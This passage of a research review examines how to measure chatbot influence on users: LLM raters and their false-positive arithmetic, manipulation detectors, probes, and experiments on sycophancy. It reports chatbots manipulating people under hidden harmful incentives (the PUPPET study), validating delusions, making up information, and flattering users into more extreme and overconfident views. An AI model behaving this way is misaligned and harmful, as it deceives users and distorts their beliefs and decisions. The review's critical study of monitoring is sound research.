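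This is a good result for so little text, since the average entry had only 12 words. All the journal writers covered the same subjects, so the result cannot come from some people having been given happier topics. But the correlation is between people's averages, so it does not show that a rater can follow one person's mood during a chat. The researchers had also asked people directly about emotional experiences, and an LLM that predicts belief change needs the same kind of check, with ratings of the belief instead of happiness.

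Heffner and colleagues also found that the chatbot's tone predicted how happy users were afterwards, even after accounting for the users' own tone. A rater that sees both sides of a conversation can therefore estimate the user's happiness more accurately by using the chatbot's words as evidence. This is a problem when measuring the chatbot's influence, because if cheerful replies raise the user's score directly, users of cheerful chatbots will seem happier even if they aren't. Researchers should at least check whether the score changes when the rater sees only the user's messages.

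### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used language models to analyze 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out all but 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of seven scales. Three scales cover the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four cover conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot or reliance on it.

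The scale for distorted beliefs mostly grades the chatbot's behaviour. Failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or making up information is severe. So in the 0.076% of conversations with severe potential (about 1,140), the chatbot did something that could mislead a user, whether or not the user believed it.

Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds was much more common. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. Chatbots most often risked distorting beliefs by validating what users already thought.

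If a conversation had at least moderate potential for harm, Opus also looked for signs that it had happened. For beliefs, these signs included statements such as "you've opened my eyes" and actions based on a false belief, such as ending a relationship. For actions, the main sign was regret. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Opus found distorted actions in about 270 conversations (0.018%) and distorted beliefs in about 720.

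Regret reflects the user's own judgment of what happened, but it is an imperfect marker. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the reply is a rejection. A user who says "I should never have sent that" may regret the result without thinking that the message misrepresented them. A measure based on regret would also miss people who still hold a false belief, and most of the users with apparently distorted beliefs still held them.

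In a separate dataset of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations with signs of actually distorted beliefs, which fits the idea that people don't notice when this happens to them. Conversations with signs of distorted actions received a lower share, partly because regret is one of the signs used to identify them, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

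### What fifty conversations can establish

Sharma and colleagues checked the seven scales against 350 human labels, all from one person who rated only 50 conversations on every scale. Opus gave the same level as that person in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Agreement within one level is a lenient test, because a rater that called every conversation "mild" would pass whenever the person had chosen anything but "severe". An Opus rating of "severe" also passes when the person chose "moderate", and the 0.076% figure depends on that distinction. With only one labeller, we can't tell how well two people would have agreed.

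The scale for authority projection is meant to find users who treat the chatbot as their master or guru, but it also flagged the reverse. When the researchers grouped 539 flagged conversations by theme, the second most common theme was users making the chatbot call *them* "Master". This error was apparent from reading the results but not from the labels.

The validation for actual harm was even weaker. The researchers adjusted the prompts until the model agreed with them about a handful of real examples, so there was no independent test. They argue that they can still be reasonably confident the false-positive rate is low, because otherwise their search for those examples would have produced many spurious detections.

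The argument does rule out a high false-positive rate. If the model flagged only 0.048% of all conversations for distorted beliefs, it wrongly flagged at most that share. But every one of those flags could still be false without anyone noticing. A false-positive rate of 0.048% would produce only two or three false flags in a search of 5,000 conversations. It would produce about 240 in a search of 500,000, but someone would have to read those conversations to discover that the flags were false.

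An example shows how quickly small error rates add up. Suppose that 0.05% of 1.5 million conversations, or 750, contain the state a researcher is looking for, and that the rater has a sensitivity of 80%. It then finds 600 of them. The number of false flags depends on the specificity:

| Specificity | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 14,993 | 4% |
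| 99.9% | 600 | 1,499 | 29% |
| 99.95% | 600 | 750 | 44% |
| 99.99% | 600 | 150 | 80% |

The last column is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. With a specificity of 99.95%, only 600 of 1,350 flags are real cases. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the positive predictive value only to 50%, because there are about two thousand ordinary conversations for every real case. At a specificity of 99.99%, the 150 false flags happen to equal the 150 missed cases, so the overall rate is exactly right, but a fifth of the flags are still false.

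A small validation sample cannot show that specificity is this high. If a rater has a false-positive rate of f, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n negative conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for f of about 3/n. Fifty negatives with no false flags would therefore show only that the false-positive rate is below about 6%. Sharma and colleagues had fewer than 50 negatives because they deliberately included severe cases. Lowering the limit to 0.05% would require about 6,000 negatives with no false flags.

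### What the screener changes

A screener makes this task easier because a conversation has to pass two models before it is counted as flagged. Sharma and colleagues' screener let through 7.4% of conversations. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.05%, the main rater could wrongly flag about 0.7% of the conversations it received. Checking that would take about 440 clean negatives, drawn at random from conversations that had passed the screener.

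The screener also removes some real cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If the same share applies here, a rater that finds 80% of the real cases it receives will find about 70% of all real cases, or 528 of the 750 in the example. Even this estimate may be too high, for two reasons. The test used Opus's ratings as the standard, so it could not reveal cases that both models miss. The screener also removed a larger share of conversations in the main study (93%) than in the test (78%), so it may have removed a larger share of real cases too.

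How much the screener reduces false flags depends on which conversations it removes. It mostly removes easy cases, such as requests for computer code, that the main rater would probably never have flagged. Both models could easily mistake a role-play about a government conspiracy for a real case. If all 750 false flags in the example were of this kind, the screener would remove none of them, and only 41% of flags would be real. If the main rater's specificity were instead still 99.95% on the conversations that get through, the rater would produce only about 55 false flags, and 91% of flags would be real. Sharma and colleagues suggest that screening may have reduced false flags but did not test this.

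Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations would be the most efficient way to estimate how many flags are correct. Suppose someone read 200 of the 1,140 conversations flagged for severe potential and confirmed 150. About 75% of the flags would then be correct, give or take six percentage points, and about 0.057% of all conversations would be real cases. The researchers viewed no user data without permission, so they could not do this with ordinary traffic. They could have done it with the conversations users had submitted as feedback, which is where their human labels came from.

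Missed cases are harder to find. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain none. Researchers would do better to read conversations that the rater scored just below the cutoff, along with some that the screener narrowly rejected.

### Correcting a rate for the rater's errors

If researchers know the rater's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate from the share of conversations flagged. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by adding up the real and false flags:

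flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%, the flagged rate of 0.076% becomes (0.00076 − 0.0005) / 0.7995, or 0.033%. Here specificity refers to the whole process, including the screener. Slightly different values lead to very different results:

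| Specificity | Severe potential for distorted beliefs (flagged: 0.076%) | Signs of actually distorted beliefs (flagged: 0.048%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.033% | about zero |
| 99.97% | 0.058% | 0.023% |
| 99.99% | 0.083% | 0.048% |
| 100% | 0.095% | 0.060% |

The published validation doesn't show which row is right. A specificity of 99.9% would make both estimates negative, which is impossible, so either the true specificity is higher or the assumed value comes from a different kind of conversation.

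The flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when the true rate is above that threshold (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*). In this example, the threshold is 0.25% for a specificity of 99.95% and 0.05% for a specificity of 99.99%. Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that their rates of actual harm are lower bounds is therefore reliable only if specificity is extremely high.

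The correction adds uncertainty because researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For a state this rare, nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the specificity estimate. Sampling error in 1.5 million conversations contributes only about ±0.004 percentage points to a flagged rate of 0.076%. But if researchers found three false flags among 6,000 labelled negatives, the corrected rate of 0.033% would have an interval from zero to about 0.10%. Narrowing that to ±0.01 points would take more than 400,000 labelled negatives. Reading a few hundred flagged conversations is a better use of a labeller's time.

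The correction also depends on how researchers choose the conversations to label. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the labelled sample contains a larger share of real cases than the traffic, as long as the model's error rates are the same in both. It fails if researchers use the model's output to choose the sample, as Moore and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both did in part. In Moore and colleagues' full sample, the model seems to miss only 4% of real cases, because many of them were selected after the model had flagged them. In the random half, it missed 24%.

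### Comparing two chatbots

A rater's errors can badly distort a comparison when they affect the two sides differently, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler summarises a rater's quality as J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error. In one test, LLM raters judged how accurately two models answered biology questions. The raters were much worse at judging one model's answers than the other's, with J at 0.09 and 0.38 for one rater. When Fiedler corrected both results with the same error rates, the comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

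Fiedler recommends reporting J, the share of real cases the rater flags minus the share of other conversations it flags, for each model, along with the difference between the models. When the state is rare, these figures are too coarse to show that a comparison is biased. Suppose that two chatbots distort users' beliefs equally often, in 0.05% of conversations, and that the rater finds 80% of these cases for both. It also wrongly flags 0.02% of the other conversations with chatbot A but 0.05% of those with chatbot B, because B's users do more role-play. In total, the rater flags 0.06% of A's conversations and 0.09% of B's, so B looks 50% worse. If researchers correct both figures with A's error rates, the estimates become 0.05% and 0.087%, and B looks 75% worse. Yet J is about 0.80 for both chatbots, and the difference of 0.0003 is too small for any realistic validation sample to detect.

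The same problem affects comparisons over time. In the feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers point out that the people giving feedback may have changed, or may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The rater's errors may have changed too, since new models write in a different style and people use them for different things. Researchers could test for this by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations from each period and checking whether the share of real cases stayed the same.

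## Detecting persuasion: whether a transcript shows that a belief moved

To test whether an LLM rater or any other instrument detects persuasion, researchers need conversations in which people recorded their own changes of mind. The first large collection came from an internet forum, several years before ChatGPT.

### A forum where people mark the reply that persuaded them

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, explain in at least 500 characters why they hold it, and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains why. For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected about 20,000 of these discussions. About 70% of the busier ones ended without a delta, even though the forum is for people who accept that they may be wrong.

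To find out which wording was associated with success, the researchers paired each winning reply with an unsuccessful reply to the same post that used similar words. They then tested how often a statistical model could predict the winner in 807 new pairs. Using length alone, the model was right about 60% of the time, because winning replies tended to be longer. Using the overlap between each reply's vocabulary and the post's, it was right 65.1% of the time. Winning replies shared more function words with the post, such as "the" and "of", but fewer content words, perhaps because they raised points the poster had not considered. They also contained more links and used calmer language.

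These signals all come from the persuader. The posters' own words were much less informative. When people compared two opening posts and guessed which author would later change their mind, they did no better than chance. The researchers' best model had an AUC of 0.54, meaning it ranked a persuadable poster above a resistant one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Persuadable posters used "I" more and "we" less, while resistant ones used more decisive words, such as "certain" and "nothing". These differences are detectable across ten thousand posts but are almost no help in predicting whether one person will change their mind.

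In 129 exchanges where a challenger replied to the poster six or more times, no challenger earned a delta. People presumably stop arguing when they are persuaded, but they also stop when they are bored. A user who changes the subject, like the man who asks for a soup recipe after hearing about his car, could be either persuaded or bored.

A delta is better evidence than an outsider's guess, because the poster awards it and says which reply earned it. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that researchers cannot infer which line of argument persuaded someone unless that person says so. But a delta is a public statement, and some posters may award one to be gracious. It also looks the same whether the poster's view softened slightly or reversed completely, and a poster who changes their mind a week later may never return to award one. Chatbot users have no such custom, and even if a user types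 "you've changed my mind", which is easy to find in a transcript, it is hard to know whether the statement is true.

### Chatbots with a hidden incentive

Shen and colleagues collected a belief rating before and after each conversation, which the forum does not provide. They call their dataset and the taxonomy behind it PUPPET. The first part of the taxonomy covers whether an influence is manipulation, based on how well it hides its aim, whether it exploits a weakness, and whether it targets the individual. The ways of exploiting a weakness fall into three families: emotional appeals such as guilt and flattery, tricks of attention such as false scarcity, and social pressure such as claims that everyone is doing it. The second part covers whether the influence was wrong, which depends on who benefits and how vulnerable the person is.

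The 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?" They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, in this case that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial. They then exchanged between five and ten messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of six versions of the chatbot:

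| Condition | Hidden incentive | Uses the participant's profile |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Harmful | Yes |
| C2 | Prosocial | Yes |
| C3 | Harmful | No |
| C4 | Prosocial | No |
| C5 | None | Yes |
| C6 | None | No |

A harmful incentive might be to make the user depend on the chatbot, work at the expense of their well-being, give up personal data or spend money. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as encouraging the user's independence. In the first four conditions, the chatbot also received three tactics at every turn, one from each family, and could use one or none.

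Ratings rose by an average of 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of 22.4 and a median near zero. The average absolute change was 15.7 points, and it was 15.8 in a small study of 115 people with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the chatbot. The average of 3.3 is a poor measure of how persuasive the chatbots were, because it combines people the chatbot was pushing towards the statement with people it was pushing away. Harmful incentives doubled the odds of a shift towards the harmful belief, which is a clearer sign of persuasion.

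### Why manipulation detectors miss belief change

Of the nine scores that Shen and colleagues took from published frameworks, only the general persuasiveness rating had a detectable correlation with the size of people's belief change (0.137). With a correlation that size, a rating one standard deviation higher predicts only about two points more belief change. The correlation was −0.022 for the prompt based on MentalManip, one of the best-known datasets for manipulation detection, and 0.039 for a prompt designed for courtroom dialogue.

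The way these detectors were developed helps explain the result. *MentalManip* (2024), by Wang, Yang and colleagues, contains 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Three students labelled each one as manipulative or not, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.596). When the researchers checked 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative, they judged 914 of the flags to be wrong. A newer model would probably agree with the students more often, but it still would not measure belief change. Film characters have no beliefs outside the script, so the dataset contains no evidence about whether manipulation works.

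Newer datasets use more natural speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) takes conversations from reality television, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) takes 5,000 dialogues from web videos. This should make detectors better at recognising manipulation in ordinary talk. But the labels still come from people who watch or read a conversation, not from the person who may have been manipulated.

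In PUPPET, readers could see the manipulation. Two annotators rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5 on how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive. Conversations with a hidden incentive averaged 4.54 and the others 1.42. It is therefore unlikely that the detectors failed to predict belief change because the chatbots hid their aims too well. A chatbot can try hard to persuade a user without changing the user's belief.

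The test was also somewhat unfair to the detectors, because it ignored direction. Suppose a chatbot secretly promotes risky investments. One user's rating of them rises from 40 to 60, and another's falls from 40 to 20 because the pitch put her off. The test counts both as a change of 20 points, although the manipulation worked only on the first user. Shen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.095 between the persuasiveness rating and signed change. That doesn't solve the problem, because a chatbot with a prosocial incentive is often trying to lower the user's rating. A fairer test would count movement towards the chatbot's goal as positive and movement away as negative.

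### What a correlation of 0.46 buys

Shen and colleagues had four language models predict people's final ratings from their opening ratings and the transcripts. The predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, but the models' errors are more informative than these correlations.

The usual summary is the root mean square error: square each error, average the squares and take the square root. For someone who predicts that nobody will change, every error is just the real change, so the result follows from the standard deviation and the mean:

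√(22.4² + 3.3²) ≈ 22.6 points

The next table compares this with the models' predictions. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, so it gives less weight to large errors.

| Prediction | Correlation with real change | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error | Average predicted change (real: 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change for anyone | none | 22.6 | 15.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
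| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.384 | 21.3 | 15.6 | 3.2 |

The best model reduced the root mean square error by about 12%. Llama and Gemini had a higher mean absolute error than a baseline that predicts no change for anyone, and DeepSeek had about the same error as that baseline.

Correcting GPT-4o's tendency to predict too little change would barely reduce its error. If predicted and actual change have a correlation of r, the lowest error a linear correction can achieve is the standard deviation of actual change multiplied by √(1 − r²). For GPT-4o, that is 22.4 × √(1 − 0.46²), or 19.9 points, and its current error is 20.0. Even a correlation of 0.70 would leave an error of 16 points.

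Suppose the man with the old car first rates the statement "I should replace my car" at 60, and a model as accurate as GPT-4o predicts that he will end at 40. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the 95% range for his actual final rating runs from about 0 to 80, so he may have turned against replacing the car or become keener on it.

Ranking people is only slightly easier than predicting their exact ratings. If predicted and real changes both follow a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.46 would correctly identify which of two people moved further towards the statement about 65% of the time. If a company flagged the tenth of users with the largest predicted shifts, about 30% of them would really be in the top tenth, compared with 10% if it flagged users at random.

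Averages over many people are more promising, but the models' biases matter more there. Llama's average prediction was three times GPT-4o's for the same conversations, so a researcher who switched from one model to the other could mistake the difference for a change in the chatbot's influence. All four models are now well out of date. Current ones may do better, but researchers would still need to calibrate them against real ratings.

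### What the opening rating could predict alone

Even this modest success may come from the opening rating, which the models also received, rather than from the transcripts. The opening rating predicts change by itself because of the limits of the scale and regression to the mean.

The data in the paper are enough for a rough estimate of how far this could take them. If ratings vary as much after the conversation as before, then

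correlation of opening rating with change = −(standard deviation of change) / (2 × standard deviation of ratings)

The paper gives 22.4 for the first standard deviation but does not report the second. Ratings spread evenly over a slider from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, which would make the correlation −22.4 / 58, or −0.39. It would be −0.45 with a standard deviation of 25 and −0.37 with 30.

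A rule that ignores the messages and predicts that high opening ratings will fall and low ones will rise might therefore correlate with real change at between 0.37 and 0.45. The language models achieved 0.38 to 0.46 with the full transcripts. Shen and colleagues conclude that the content of the conversations provides meaningful information about belief change, but they report no baseline without the transcripts, so their correlations can't establish this. The models may have made good use of the transcripts and poor use of the opening ratings, or the reverse.

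The same problem affects the comparison between detecting manipulation and predicting belief change. The predictors saw the opening rating and had to match the signed change, while the manipulation detectors had to match only the size of the change, without seeing that rating. The gap between 0.137 and 0.46 therefore doesn't show that asking a model about belief change works better than asking it about manipulation.

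One result suggests that the conversation mattered. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.54 in C1, where the chatbot had a harmful incentive and used the participant's profile. In C2, where the incentive was prosocial, the four models' correlations ranged from only 0.18 to 0.34. A rule based only on opening ratings would probably have worked about equally well in both. Shen and colleagues suggest that belief change is easier to predict when the chatbot's strategy is more obvious. But each condition had only about 170 people, and C1 and C2 were the best and worst of six conditions. For three of the four models, the size of the errors did not differ significantly between conditions.

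The dataset is public, so other researchers could settle the question by comparing the following predictions:

- A regression on the opening rating and the statement. The statement matters because it explains 23.1% of the variation in opening ratings, so people probably drift back towards the average for their own statement, not towards 50.
- A language model with the same two pieces of information and no transcript.
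- The same model with the transcript of another participant who discussed the same statement.
- The same model with the right transcript.

If the last prediction is clearly more accurate than the others for people whose data weren't used in fitting, the improvement comes from the person's own conversation. Someone else's transcript is a useful control because it shows what conversations on the subject usually contain, but not how this person responded.

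These transcripts also limit what any reader could find. A participant who told the chatbot "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to" had to rate whether AI can provide emotional or mental health support, but someone could discuss loneliness for ten messages without expressing an opinion on that. A transcript measure would be more likely to detect a change in belief if the user was arguing about the statement being rated.

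### Reading persuasion from a model's internal states

Asking a language model for a written judgment is slow if a researcher wants one after every message. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tried a cheaper method. As a language model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers at each step, called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses them to predict something about the text. With two possible outcomes, it amounts to

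probability of persuasion = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training finds the weights and the constant that best separate the examples. If a company's model is already processing a conversation, running the probe costs almost nothing extra.

The researchers trained their probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, as it processed dialogues written by GPT-4o. The persuader succeeded in about 100 of these and failed in another 100. They then tested the probe on two other collections. In the first, language models played both parts and GPT-4 supplied the labels. The probe separated successes from failures perfectly by the second-to-last turn, but this shows only that it can track the conventions of machine-written dialogue.

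The second collection, PersuasionForGood, was a harder test, with real people trying to persuade one another to donate to a charity. The label was whether the person being persuaded decided to donate. The probe was most accurate around the middle of the conversation, when people usually announced their decision, and became less accurate when given the rest.

In one conversation, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion dropped sharply when a person wrote "I just can't see doing that". It rose again at the end, when the speakers exchanged pleasantries such as "Have a nice day!" The probe largely measures expressed agreement, and it wrongly counts politeness as agreement.

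Another weakness of the test set is that GPT-4.1 wrote some of the conversations that end in refusal, because the researchers had too few real ones. A probe could therefore score well partly by telling machine-written text from human text. Leaving the generated conversations out of the test would remove that shortcut.

Jaipersaud and colleagues did not compare the probe with belief ratings from before and after a conversation. The correlation of 0.137 in PUPPET does not test the probe either. Shen and colleagues credit that score to Jaipersaud and colleagues' paper, but obtained it by prompting a language model to rate persuasiveness. A decision to donate is a valuable criterion in its own right, but the results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that success at predicting actions would not show that the probe can detect belief change.

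### The chatbot's words and the user's words

In a transcript, the chatbot's messages show how much persuasive material the user received, and the user's messages give some evidence of how they responded. A rater that sees both may rely mostly on the chatbot's messages.

Experiments give good reason to expect that a chatbot's messages carry some information about whether the user's belief moved. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* varied how detailed the AI's replies were and found that more detailed replies moved people further towards the AI's position. Because the experiment controlled the replies, the detail must have caused the difference. A rater could therefore predict belief change to some extent from how detailed the chatbot's replies were, without reading the user's messages.

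Correlations from ordinary conversations are harder to interpret, because the chatbot also reacts to the user. Akbulut and colleagues found that belief change was more common when the model maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings, and less common when it appealed to fear or guilt. Appeals to fear may put people off, but a model may also use them when a user is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and the lack of belief change.

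The same message can also affect people differently. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, people in India differed from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons of beliefs and actions, though culture may not be the only reason, because the topics varied somewhat between countries. A score based only on the chatbot's text would be the same for two users who received the same replies, even if one was convinced and the other annoyed. Such a score might help a company compare the likely influence of two models, but it cannot show which users changed their minds.

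Only the user's messages can show that a belief moved, and explicit agreement may not be the best sign. If the man with the car asks which garages are open on Saturday, he is probably planning the repair, even if he never concedes the argument. He probably isn't planning it if he types "You're right" and then asks about leasing offers. A rater could look for questions and plans that only make sense if the user has accepted a claim. This seems more promising than counting polite concessions, but like any other marker, it would need to be tested against belief ratings.

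Researchers could test whether a rater relies on the chatbot's messages or the user's by running it on each alone and on both together, including the opening rating each time. As an invented example, suppose the opening rating alone predicts belief change with a correlation of 0.40, adding the chatbot's messages raises this to 0.46, and adding the user's messages as well leaves it at 0.46. The rater would then be estimating how persuasive the chatbot was, not detecting whether this user was persuaded. If adding the user's messages instead raised the correlation to 0.55, those messages would contain evidence of how the user responded.

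The separation is never complete, because each side repeats some of what the other said. A chatbot that writes "I understand that you're still not convinced" reveals the user's position. Researchers could remove such sentences, or use PersuasionTrace's ratings after every message to check whether including a user's reply improves on predictions from the chatbot's previous message alone. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset follows people through repeated persuasive chats with AI, so it could help researchers study influence that builds up over several conversations. One of its stated uses is to develop measures of influence from text. Researchers could also use it to check whether a user who sounds convinced in one conversation still argues from the new position in the next.

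## Detecting agreement produced by sycophancy

Agreement produced by sycophancy is even harder to detect in a transcript than persuasion, because the user may take the same side in the last message as in the first. A persuasive chatbot moves users towards its position, so researchers can look for a change, but a sycophantic chatbot moves towards the user's position. If it tells the man with the old car that buying a new one is a brilliant idea, he may keep the same opinion but become surer of it or less willing to consider a repair.

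Measuring a user's beliefs before and after a conversation might not reveal the effect of sycophancy. Suppose he rates the statement "I should replace my car" at 60, and a balanced answer about the costs would have lowered his rating to 50. The chatbot flatters him instead, and he stays at 60. His rating is ten points higher than it would have been, but a change score, which is a reasonable criterion for persuasion, would put the effect at zero.

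### Would the user have said this anyway?

The effect of sycophancy on one person is a difference between two outcomes:

effect = rating after a sycophantic reply − rating the same person would have given after a non-sycophantic reply

A transcript shows only one of these outcomes, and testing the man again with a different chatbot would not help, because he would remember the first answer. Researchers therefore have to randomly assign many people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot and compare the average outcomes.

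Researchers also have to decide what the non-sycophantic chatbot should do. If the comparison is with a chatbot that argues against a new car, and that chatbot would have lowered the man's rating to 40, then flattery seems to have an effect of 20 points, but half of that comes from the other chatbot's opposition. To isolate sycophancy, the comparison chatbot should give the same information in an equally friendly tone, without slanting it towards the user. Few experiments make exactly this comparison, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

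### Sycophantic conversations that changed few opinions

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the UK. Most talked about feminism with GPT-4o by voice for up to 12 minutes. The researchers told the AI to maintain that feminism had gone too far, maintain that it had not gone far enough, or take no particular side. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. Everyone rated their view before and afterwards, from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far).

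Compared with the control group, opinion ratings fell by 0.96 points when the AI argued "not far enough", rose by 0.38 when it argued "too far", and fell by 0.37 when it had no assigned side.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then labelled each of the 452 transcripts as sycophantic or not. It found sycophancy in 98% of conversations where the AI had no assigned side and in 87% of the others. People in sycophantic conversations felt more aligned with the AI, felt better, and found it more persuasive, but sycophancy was not associated with opinion change. Users who call a chatbot convincing may therefore mostly be describing how pleasant the conversation was.

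This is weak evidence that sycophancy does not change beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that they did not randomise sycophancy, and by their percentages only about 40 conversations were not sycophantic. They also counted an AI as sycophantic if it disagreed so gently that the user's view went effectively unchallenged, so the label partly measures politeness. They checked Gemini's labels on 19 held-out transcripts, but perhaps two of these were not sycophantic, which is too few to show that Gemini can recognise when sycophancy is absent.

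The main coefficient, −0.05, is also a poor test of entrenchment, because if flattery pushed people on both sides further out, their movements would cancel out in the average. A better test is whether the association with sycophancy depended on a person's opening rating. Entrenchment would make this interaction coefficient positive, but it was −0.13, with a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.05. Even at the top of that interval, someone who started four points above the middle would move only 0.2 points further out than someone who started in the middle. This is evidence against a large entrenchment effect, though it is limited by the lack of randomisation.

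In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured how much both the participants and the chatbot changed their positions. They had people debate one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service, with a GPT-4o chatbot that started out opposing their view. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web. After at least ten minutes, the researchers asked participants to rate the topic again and had the chatbot rate it too, based on the conversation.

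On a five-point scale, participants who debated the standard chatbot changed their ratings by an average of 0.87 points in either direction, compared with 0.75 in the control group, a difference that was not significant. The chatbot's own ratings changed by 1.19 points, and by 1.48 when it had personal information about the participant. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the chatbot had changed its rating, and in 36 mainly because the participant had.

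We can't conclude that the chatbot's sycophancy had no effect on these people, because there was no comparison version that kept to its position. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that kept arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief substantially. By backing down, this chatbot may have kept some people from changing their minds, which would be an effect of sycophancy even though their ratings stayed the same. The analysis also covers people's positions but not their confidence, which sycophancy might be expected to affect first.

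### Experiments that found effects

Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomised whether the chatbot was sycophantic in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). In their live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

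People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Their trust in the chatbot was 8% to 9% higher, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher.

Another 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict described to them and read a single reply. The effects on how strongly people felt they were in the right were larger here, at 1.55 and 2.07 points in two experiments. People probably hold firmer views of their own conflicts than of invented ones. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a significant difference to these judgments.

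The participants in the invented conflicts also wrote letters to the other person involved. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of letters in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. This is the most useful result for a language measure because it shows that sycophancy can change what people write. But people might not reveal the same change in their messages to a chatbot.

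The size of these effects is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked for ratings only after the conversation, so the difference may have arisen because the sycophantic chatbot made people feel more justified or because the disapproving one made them feel guilty.

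*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering this, with three political experiments involving 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that questioned them, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their attitude and their certainty before and after. The second experiment used abortion, immigration and healthcare as topics.

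Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users are therefore unlikely to complain in the chat that a sycophantic chatbot is biased, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that it was unbiased.

The third experiment separated validation from facts. One-sided facts were the main cause of the increases in extremity and certainty, while validation mostly made the conversations more enjoyable. This fits Frantzi and colleagues' finding that sycophancy was related to people's experience but not to their opinions, since their label mostly captured how the AI treated the user. A detector trained to recognise flattery could therefore miss the replies that most increase users' certainty.

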